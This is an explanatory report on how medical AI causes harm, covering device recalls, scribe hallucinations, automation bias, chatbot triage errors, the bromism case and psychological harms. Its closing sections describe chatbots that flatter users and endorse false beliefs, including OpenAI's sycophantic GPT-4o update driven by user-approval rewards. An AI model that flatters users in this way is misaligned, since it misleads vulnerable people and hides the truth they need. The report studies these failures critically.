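$$\text{reports} = \text{operations} \times P(\text{problem per operation}) \times P(\text{someone reports it})$$

Only the middle term describes the device, and the FDA's database lacks the figures needed to isolate it. FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* explains that manufacturers and hospitals must report certain events, while doctors and patients may choose to. Several people can report the same event. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to measure changes in rates over time, because people underreport events and the database doesn't record how often hospitals use a device.

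Reports could have increased this much without any change in the device, as an example with invented figures shows. The first period lasted about three years and the second about four, so at the same yearly rate 8 reports would become about 11. If hospitals also performed five times as many TruDi operations a year, the total would rise to about 53. If staff also became twice as likely to report a problem, perhaps because they had heard of recalls or lawsuits, it would reach about 107. The real figures could be quite different, and the update may have made TruDi more dangerous, but we can't tell from the counts alone which explanation is right.

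The system also had other faults during the second period. In November 2021, Acclarent recalled 1,543 TruDi suction instruments because they were incorrectly calibrated, and warned that this could lead to carotid damage, according to RegDataLab (2021). RecallCheck's *FDA Device Recall #Z-2507-2024* (2024) lists a recall of 265 more in July 2024 for the same kind of fault. Acclarent had already recalled miscalibrated instruments in March 2019, two years before it announced the AI features, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0825-2020* (2020).

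A September 2023 recall of the TruDi navigation system involved a software version that displayed the tips of certain curettes (scraping instruments) in the wrong place. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as a software design change and lists leaks of cerebrospinal fluid and damage to the skull base among the possible results. That description could fit a mistake in either ordinary code or a learned model.

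Other devices of this type also give wrong positions. *Adverse Events Associated With Image-Guided Sinus Navigation in Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2022), an analysis of FDA reports on all sinus navigation systems from 2018 to 2022, counted 427 events of imprecision and 14 leaks of cerebrospinal fluid. The odds of a leak were 16.5 times as high with imprecision as with other device problems. This estimate is very uncertain (3.7 to 74) because leaks were rare, but it supports the idea that a wrong position can lead to an injury. The analysis does not link these errors to machine learning.

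According to the clearance summary, the third version of TruDi, from 2023, finds the instrument's tip with the same magnetic tracking as the second, which is another reason for caution about blaming the AI. If the learned features only outline anatomy and suggest routes, they would not directly cause the error in most of the injury reports. They could still mislead a surgeon, for example by drawing an artery in the wrong place even when the tip is shown correctly. To find out what happened in a particular operation, an investigator would need the software version, the stored scan, the instrument's calibration and a record of which features the surgeon had switched on.

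### What a recall does and does not show

Recalls are firmer evidence than individual reports because a company has acknowledged a problem. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 (6.3%) of the devices. The makers attributed 109 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost function. Another 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards.

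Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) occurred within a year of clearance, but Lee and colleagues estimated that 96.6% of devices got through their first year without a recall. They counted each pairing of a device and a recall number as a separate event, so one fault could count several times.

They say the 43% is about double the figure for all devices cleared by the same route, known as 510(k), in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference because many AI devices are new. A device cleared in 2023 could not have had a recall in its fifth year by November 2024, so a newer group of products will tend to have a higher share of early recalls even if its products are no worse.

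A recalled product can also stay in use. In September 2023, hospitals kept their TruDi systems but had to stop using the affected curettes until they installed new software. A recall does not establish that anyone was hurt, or that the learned part of a device was at fault. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a slightly lower figure, 43 recalled devices out of 903. Companies had recalled 2.1% of the software-only products and 12.1% of those that combined software with hardware. Physical parts give a device more ways to fail, so many recalls of "AI devices" may have little to do with AI. Ren and colleagues most often found problems with how people used the recalled devices, including uses the manufacturer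 had not expected.

Both teams found more recalls among devices without reported clinical testing. Lee and colleagues estimated that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for those devices. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but the link was much less certain after they adjusted for other differences. Neither study shows that testing would have prevented the recalls, because companies that test their products may also be more careful in other ways.

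Tests of whether the devices improve patients' health are even rarer. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the devices to registered trials, and only three of those trials measured an outcome such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. They found the trials through links in FDA summaries, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

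### Alerts that never arrive and labels on the wrong body part

Like the Epic sepsis model, Medtronic's LINQ heart monitors can fail to raise an alert. The monitors, which doctors implant under the skin, use a deep-learning system to filter out false alerts, and this system may also remove a true one.

Reuters found at least 16 reports to the FDA claiming that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. None mentioned an injury. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to the way the system displayed data, or to "user confusion", and said no patient had been harmed. It declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case, so outsiders cannot check its count. The company acknowledges in its literature that the AI can misclassify real abnormal rhythms.

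Even if Medtronic is right that the display caused some of the problems, a doctor who overlooks an event because the screen is confusing is as unaware of it as one whose monitor missed it. The cause does matter for the repair, because retraining the model would not fix the screen.

Another report claimed that the algorithm in Sonio Detect, a prenatal ultrasound program, labeled the wrong parts of a fetus. The report did not mention harm to any patient, and the software's owner, Samsung Medison, said the report did not indicate a safety issue. If the person reading the image checks the anatomy before accepting the label, a wrong label is easier to catch than a missing alert because the image is still on the screen.

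### Invented lines in the medical record

Many doctors now use "AI scribes", which record a consultation, turn the speech into text and draft a note. The software can invent something nobody said, such as a drug or a symptom, or leave out a word like "not". If the doctor signs the note without noticing the error, the next clinician may prescribe based on a false statement that looks like any other entry in the record.

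In 2024, Allison Koenecke and colleagues published a study of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, using recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. The researchers judged 38% of these invented passages potentially harmful, for instance because they added violence. They were more common when speakers paused for longer. Whisper generates likely text, and during a silence it has little sound to constrain that text. Patients who are ill, confused or recovering from a stroke may pause a lot.

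The recordings were not medical consultations, and OpenAI has since changed its models. But the Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians were using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla. Nabla deleted the original audio for data-safety reasons, so doctors could not check a doubtful line in the transcript against the recording.

Errors can also arise after transcription, when a language model summarises the conversation. In 2025, Elham Asgari and colleagues, some of whom worked for a scribe company, had clinicians check 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes. The clinicians found invented information in 1.47% of the sentences and rated 44% of these errors as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. At that rate, if errors occurred independently, a 20-sentence note would have about a one in four chance of containing invented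 information and a one in eight chance of containing a major error of this kind. The figures combine results from a range of experimental setups, some of which did much better than others.

These rates describe drafts, which doctors can correct. Paul Lukac and colleagues (2025) tested two scribes in a randomised trial with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles. The doctors reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and the trial recorded one mild safety event. This is better evidence about patients than an error rate for drafts, and it is fairly reassuring. But a trial lasting a couple of months would probably miss an injury caused by another doctor relying on a false entry a year later.

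### Why clinicians follow wrong advice

All of these safeguards depend on clinicians noticing errors, and automation bias makes that less likely. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms for suspicion of cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

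| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the right grade less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment is less informative about how much harm to expect in a clinic, because the suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later images, the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers, and a wrong grade does not always change a woman's care.

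Researchers also need to know how clinicians do unaided to tell whether bad advice is worse than none. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues measured this in a randomised study, also from 2023, in which 457 US clinicians diagnosed written cases of patients with breathing failure. They were right 73% of the time without AI. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. On these figures, a tool that behaved like the biased model for more than about one patient in five, and like the ordinary model for the rest, would lower clinicians' overall accuracy.

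Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, released as a preprint in 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of instruction on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who got sound advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment.

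The average probably understates the effect of a single wrong answer, because both groups received sound advice on the other three cases. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the three cases with flawed advice was about 28 points. The trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable to wrong advice, but it was small and had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show how much worse they did than they would have done alone or without the training.

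Emely Rosbach and colleagues found a much smaller figure in an experiment published in 2025. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved accuracy overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct first answer in 7% of cases. Committing to an answer first may have protected the experts. The figure may also be lower because the task was different and the definition was stricter, counting only answers that changed from right to wrong.

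### Loss of skill

A clinician who relies on AI for long enough may also become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to detect such growths at the end of 2021. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

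A drop of that size could matter for patients. In a large US study from 2014, Douglas Corley and colleagues found that each extra percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of later bowel cancer. But Budzyń and colleagues did not track whether any patients developed cancer as a result of the drop.

The comparison has the same weakness as the TruDi counts, because other things may have changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the centres' workload had grown sharply. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas. The detection rate with AI switched on was 25.3%, also lower than the rate before the centres had AI. A heavier workload or a change in patients could explain why both later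 rates were lower, but so could a loss of skill if the AI made up for only part of it.

Three months is also a short time for doctors who have done thousands of procedures to lose an ability. They may instead have grown used to waiting for the software to mark a growth, and searched less actively when it was off. A trial that randomly gave some doctors AI for a year and then tested every participant without it would be more convincing.

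Doctors can lose skill without patients being worse off while the AI is working. Saeed Soleymanjahi and colleagues combined 44 randomised trials in 2024 and found that doctors detected adenomas in about 45% of patients when they used AI and 37% when they did not. The loss of skill is most dangerous when the software is unavailable or misses something, because patients then rely on the doctor's own ability.

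### Trials in which patients did better

For comparison with Dratsch's experiment, a large Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas. Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported in January 2026 that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, with no increase in the false-positive rate. Cancers found between screenings numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse.

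The result is compatible with the experiments on automation bias. Radiologists in the trial may still have followed some wrong suggestions, but the software was right often enough, and a second reader still checked the images most likely to show cancer.

Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues tested an AI that read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and alerted doctors to patients at high risk of dying. Their randomised trial, published in 2024, included 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group with alerts and 4.3% in the group without, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. Most of the benefit was among patients with high-risk readings, who also received more intensive care.

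The alerts helped by prompting doctors to examine patients they might otherwise have overlooked. A false alert of this kind usually leads to an unnecessary examination. If the system misses a patient, they receive the care they would have had anyway, unless the doctor takes the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient is safe.

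## Wrong chatbot answers that people act on

Someone at home who asks a chatbot about a pain usually has only their own knowledge to check the answer against, whereas a doctor can compare an AI system's output with a scan or with the patient in the room. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41%, or about one in eight US adults, said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health professional.

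### From a missing fact to an injury

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which writes a reply by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next in the conversation. People without medical training often don't know which facts matter, so their first message may leave out the one that distinguishes a harmless cause of their symptoms from a dangerous one. A doctor would ask for the missing fact, whereas a chatbot can ask but often gives advice first.

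In May 2026, Hua and colleagues typed "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" into ChatGPT. The reply recommended sitting or lying down, then listed about a dozen symptoms that should prompt a 911 call and common causes such as dehydration and anxiety. The questions that would have narrowed down the cause came at the end, and a dizzy person might not read that far.

Hua and colleagues also gave 11 models 269 patient messages based on medical consultations. In 74 of these messages, the right next step was to ask for more information, but the models did so only 19% of the time on average. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. The most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent visit to a doctor. This can cause harm because a person who already has a recommendation may not go on to mention an urgent symptom, such as weakness in one arm.

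A chatbot's guess usually reads like an answer based on all the facts. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers asked chatbots to rate their confidence on psychiatric cases. The chatbots gave high ratings 95.6% of the time, including for all 23 emergencies that they classed as less urgent. Because the ratings are almost always high, they don't help users decide which answers to check more carefully.

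An invented fact, such as a treatment that doesn't exist, is easier to catch than some other wrong answers because the user can look it up. In 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues put one made-up detail, such as a fictitious disease or test, into each of 300 short clinical cases. Six models repeated or elaborated on the made-up detail in 50% to 82% of their responses. A patient who misremembers the name of a diagnosis could cause the same error.

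A missing warning is harder to notice, because nothing in the answer prompts the user to look for it. False reassurance offers a harmless explanation for a dangerous symptom, which is often what a worried person hopes to read. With wrong urgency, the chatbot may identify the illness correctly but recommend waiting too long. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports a test that rated a fifth of the answers from five popular chatbots "highly problematic". That label covers answers of varying danger, so it doesn't show how many would have hurt someone.

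### The man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department and said that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had studied nutrition in college and had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride. He could find advice only on cutting down sodium, so he experimented on himself by cutting out chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

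Bromide was once a common ingredient in medicines for insomnia and anxiety, but too much of it causes bromism, a poisoning that can affect the skin, nerves and mind. The man was very thirsty but suspicious of any water the staff offered him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold.

The diagnosis was difficult because the hospital's chloride test also picks up bromide, so his chloride appeared high even though he had been avoiding it. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. He spent three weeks in hospital, where he received fluids and an antipsychotic drug. He recovered, and was still well without the drug two weeks after he went home.

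The blood test makes the bromide poisoning almost certain and gives the patient's psychological symptoms a measurable physical cause. ChatGPT's part is much less certain. Eichenberger and colleagues never saw the conversation and could only infer from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. He recalled reading that bromide could replace chloride, but they thought the reply was probably about some other use, such as cleaning.

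They then asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what chloride can be replaced with. The reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account believable, though it doesn't prove what he read. If his question mentioned food, ChatGPT might have given a warning, which he might have ignored.

If his account is right, ChatGPT could have contributed to the injury without stating anything false. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses. The answer would have been suitable for someone mixing a cleaning product, but it left out that bromide is toxic when eaten regularly in place of salt.

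OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, responded by pointing to its terms, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. The terms state that the service is not for diagnosing or treating health conditions and that users should not rely on its output as a sole source. The first term doesn't fit this case very well, because the man wanted to change his diet, not treat a condition. The second fits better, but people seldom think about the terms when they read an answer. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports that OpenAI also said in 2025 that it was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice. Such a prompt has a better chance of working because users see it when they are deciding what to do.

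A wrong answer can also do damage by delaying a trip to hospital. In 2024, Jonathan Saenger and colleagues published the case of a man who developed double vision after a procedure to treat an irregular heartbeat. He consulted ChatGPT, accepted its suggestion that the cause was harmless, and put off going to hospital. Doctors there diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that can come shortly before a full stroke. Such an attack by definition leaves no lasting damage, so the delay mainly exposed him to the risk of having a stroke at home, without treatment.

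### People did worse than the models they were using

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on whether chatbots improve people's decisions overall. Case reports can't show whether they do, because doctors don't write up the patients who got good advice. The experiment ran between August and October 2024 with 1,298 adults in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. For each scenario they read, participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

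Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

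| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the chatbots named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and picked the right level of care in at most 44.2%. The control group picked the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

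Information got lost in both directions between the participants and the models. On average, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but about 69% of the time when a participant described it. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

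The larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, as participants left about half of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were right. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 39% were right, so participants chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

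Small differences in wording could also change the advice completely. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. One reply recommended lying down in a dark room, and the other recommended emergency care. In KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), Bean said the participant who got the right advice had described "the worst headache I've ever had". Doctors are taught to ask whether a headache is the worst a patient has ever had, so the patient doesn't have to think to mention it.

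Ordinary testing before release would probably have missed these problems. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a topic, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

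The risk of bodily injury depends more on the level of care people choose than on whether they can name the illness, and the chatbots made no detectable difference to that choice. The experiment therefore shows that the chatbots failed to help, but not that they led more people to stay at home with an emergency. The participants were also healthy people reading about someone else's symptoms, and the models they used are now old. OpenAI told KIOS that it had since corrected some of the problems. That may well be true of the models' medical knowledge, but knowledge was not the main weakness in this experiment, and the newer models in Hua and colleagues' test still seldom asked for missing facts.

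### Emergencies that chatbots rated too low

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team mostly at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage, meaning its decisions about how urgently someone needs care. The team wrote 60 cases and ran each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department.

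ChatGPT Health recommended care within 24 to 48 hours, instead of emergency care, in 33 of 64 responses (52%) to clear emergencies. The 52% figure made headlines, but it covers only two illnesses. A worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The other illness was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin turns the blood acidic. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis. Combining the two sets gives an error rate of 17% (33 of 192), so the headline figure depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers included.

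In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health's explanations included the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign that he was not breathing well enough. But they discounted it, partly because he could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that the system recognises classic emergencies but does badly when the danger lies in how the illness is likely to progress.

A remark from a friend or relative could also change the chatbot's answer. In cases where doctors considered two levels of urgency acceptable, such remarks raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%. Nearly all the changed answers stayed within the acceptable range, so this is weaker evidence of danger than the missed emergencies.

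Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that OpenAI had said ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". But the company had also promoted the tool as a guide to how soon users should see a clinician, which is triage. KIOS reports a more substantial reply from an OpenAI spokesperson, who objected that the study did not represent how people use ChatGPT. Ramaswamy and colleagues had required a single choice from four letters, whereas real users can read a full answer and write back.

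Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined this objection by giving the same cases to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept the medical facts the same and changed the wording of the message and the form of the answer. On the emergency cases, the results varied threefold:

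| Message | Form of answer | Emergencies scored as too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One of four letters | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

In every "miss" in the last row, the chatbot told the patient to see a doctor the same day, and often to go to the emergency department if some reading was high or a symptom returned. The scoring scale had no same-day category, so this advice counted as the 24-to-48-hour option. The doctor who checked a sample of the answers also disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department.

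The objection is therefore partly right, and 52% is not a reliable estimate of the share of real emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses. But the objection doesn't show that the product is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself, because it is not available in their region. ChatGPT Health also chose the 24-to-48-hour option directly, so its errors did not come from a researcher converting same-day advice into a letter. The asthma errors may partly reflect a disagreement between doctors, but the five ketoacidosis errors are harder to defend because that condition is always an emergency.

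The test by Hua and colleagues included newer models and let them answer in free text. GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care for 16% of the 51 messages that called for it, and Claude Opus 4.7 for 20%. The short safety instruction lowered these rates to 10% and 14%, but it also made both models recommend professional care more often when it was unnecessary or premature. That rate rose from 43% to 57% for GPT-5.5 and from 34% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.7. Carmakers face the same trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms when they set a braking threshold.

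These percentages are rough because each urgent message counts for two percentage points, and GPT-5.5 both helped write the cases and classified the replies. The researchers also limited replies to about 225 words, which may have cut off some advice that came late in long answers.

### Do chatbots also send people to care they would have missed?

Wrong advice has to be weighed against what people would have done without it. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told KIOS that he encourages patients to use these tools because care is expensive and hard to get, and the tools' advice is much better than nothing. But *Solidarity or Segregation?*, a commentary on ChatGPT Health, raises the concern that people who can't easily see a doctor may take a friendly, persuasive answer as a substitute for one.

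A simple calculation shows what the balance depends on. Let $s$ be the share of people with an emergency who would have stayed home without the chatbot, and $m$ the share of emergencies it misses. If everyone follows the advice, the net share who get to hospital because of it is

$$s(1-m) - (1-s)m = s - m$$

Suppose a chatbot misses 15% of emergencies and everyone follows its advice. If 30% of people would otherwise have stayed home, then out of 1,000 people with emergencies, it sends an extra 255 to hospital and keeps 105 away, a net gain of 150. If only 10% would have stayed home, it sends an extra 85 and keeps 135 away, a net loss of 50. The chatbot could therefore help people who tend to ignore symptoms but endanger people who would have gone to hospital anyway.

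The evidence that such tools improve decisions comes mostly from products built to assess symptoms. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues that examined both the care people intended to seek and the care they went on to use. The study found that an AI symptom-assessment platform reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care. However, a platform designed for this task may prompt users for missing facts far more consistently than a general chatbot.

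A systematic review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found that these tools rated 2% to 17% of cases as less urgent than they were. None of the studies reported a serious adverse event caused by the AI, and one found that patients reached suitable care sooner during a surge of Covid-19. The studies were too small to rule out rare injuries. Even if all 877 assessments behind the 17% figure had been followed up completely and none had led to a serious injury, that result would be compatible with an injury rate of up to about 1 in 290, by the rule of thumb given earlier.

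Good advice may help less than the calculation suggests, because patients don't always follow it. In one study in the review, 53% of the patients whom the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some of them may have been right to stay away, since the tool could have been wrong.

The experiment by Bean and colleagues gives the most direct evidence on general chatbots, and it provides little evidence that general chatbots push people towards care. Participants tended to underestimate how serious the scenarios were, whether or not they used a chatbot. GPT-4o users tended to choose slightly more urgent care than the control group, but the difference was too small to be convincing.

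The calculation also assumes that a chatbot misses the same share of emergencies among people who would have stayed home as among everyone else. It probably misses a larger share among those who would have stayed home, because people are most likely to do so when an emergency doesn't look like one, and those were the emergencies that ChatGPT Health rated too low. For example, a man with worsening asthma may decide he can wait because he can still talk, and ChatGPT Health gave much the same reason for its low rating.

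## How conversations with chatbots can cause psychological injury

A single wrong answer from a chatbot may lead someone to delay going to hospital, but the psychological injuries people attribute to chatbots usually develop over hundreds or thousands of messages, as each reply influences what the user thinks and writes next. A chatbot may miss signs that its user is in crisis, agree with a false or hopeless belief, or follow its safety training less reliably as the conversation gets longer. A company may also abruptly change or withdraw a chatbot that someone depends on. These failures can occur together, but they come from different choices in training and design.

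### Missed signs of a crisis

AI companies train chatbots to suggest a crisis line to users who say they are thinking of suicide. But many people in danger don't say so directly, and some feel very good. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a user who has not slept for two nights and says enthusiastically that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. This could be mania, a state of abnormally high energy in which people may take serious risks. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and could reinforce the idea by responding with curiosity.

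This happens partly because training rewards a chatbot for helping with the immediate request. A question about the best route for a night drive looks ordinary unless the model connects it with the user's lack of sleep. Companies also use classifiers, separate programs that score text for danger and block a reply if the score passes a threshold. According to OpenAI, when ChatGPT's safeguards failed to block something, the classifier had usually underestimated how serious it was. A lower threshold would catch more crises but would also block more replies to novelists, students and people who are joking.

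In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), Jared Moore and colleagues tested whether language models could replace therapists. They first reviewed clinical guidelines to establish what a good therapist does, then ran experiments on models including GPT-4o. In one experiment, they gave the models short descriptions of people with different conditions and asked questions such as whether the model would work closely with the person described. The models' answers showed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression.

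In another experiment, models replied to messages that showed signs of delusions, mania, suicidal thoughts and other conditions. They responded inappropriately about a fifth of the time, whereas human therapists responded appropriately to the same messages 93% of the time. Some models, for example, failed to address the delusion of a user who claimed to be dead. Larger and newer models also made these mistakes, which suggests that improving a model's general ability isn't enough to give it clinical judgement. However, the experiment used only a small set of short messages, and it measured the quality of replies rather than their effects on patients.

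The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered the public a chatbot called Tessa for people at risk of eating disorders, so it had reason to expect vulnerable users. In May 2023, when NEDA was about to close its telephone helpline, Sharon Maxwell, who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried the chatbot. She reported that it advised her to count calories, weigh herself regularly and eat fewer calories than she burned. A doctor might give similar advice to a healthy adult who wants to lose weight, but it can sustain an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa offline soon after Maxwell published her account.

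The original Tessa could not have generated this advice, because it only delivered lessons about body image that researchers had written in advance. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues had tested that version in a randomised trial of 700 women at risk of an eating disorder. Women who used it worried less about their weight and shape after three and six months than women on a waiting list. Cass, the company that ran the software, later added generative AI as part of an upgrade. NEDA said it had not known about the change, while Cass said its contract allowed it. The trial therefore gave good evidence only about the original version, which users were no longer getting.

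Tessa's advice was hazardous, but nobody has documented an injury from it. NEDA said it had not seen such replies before, though more than 2,500 people had used the chatbot. This is only mildly reassuring, because someone with an active eating disorder might welcome advice on losing weight and not want to report it.

### Agreement that strengthens a false belief

Sycophancy, or undue agreement with the user, comes largely from training on human approval. The developer has the model write replies, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. If one signal reflects what users like, and users like agreement, the model will learn to agree.

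In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with an agreeable chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies as better. A company that relies on such ratings will therefore reward excessive agreement, although becoming more stubborn in a conflict is not itself a psychological injury.

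On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

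A small change in weights can reverse which reply scores higher overall. In an invented example, an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 on user approval.

| Weight of main signal and approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Neither reply has changed, but with the second set of weights, training pushes the model towards flattery.

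OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before the release. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Its safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. In a small trial, ordinary users seemed to like the new model, as would be expected with a model that flattered them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway because the users' response was positive, and later said this was "the wrong call".

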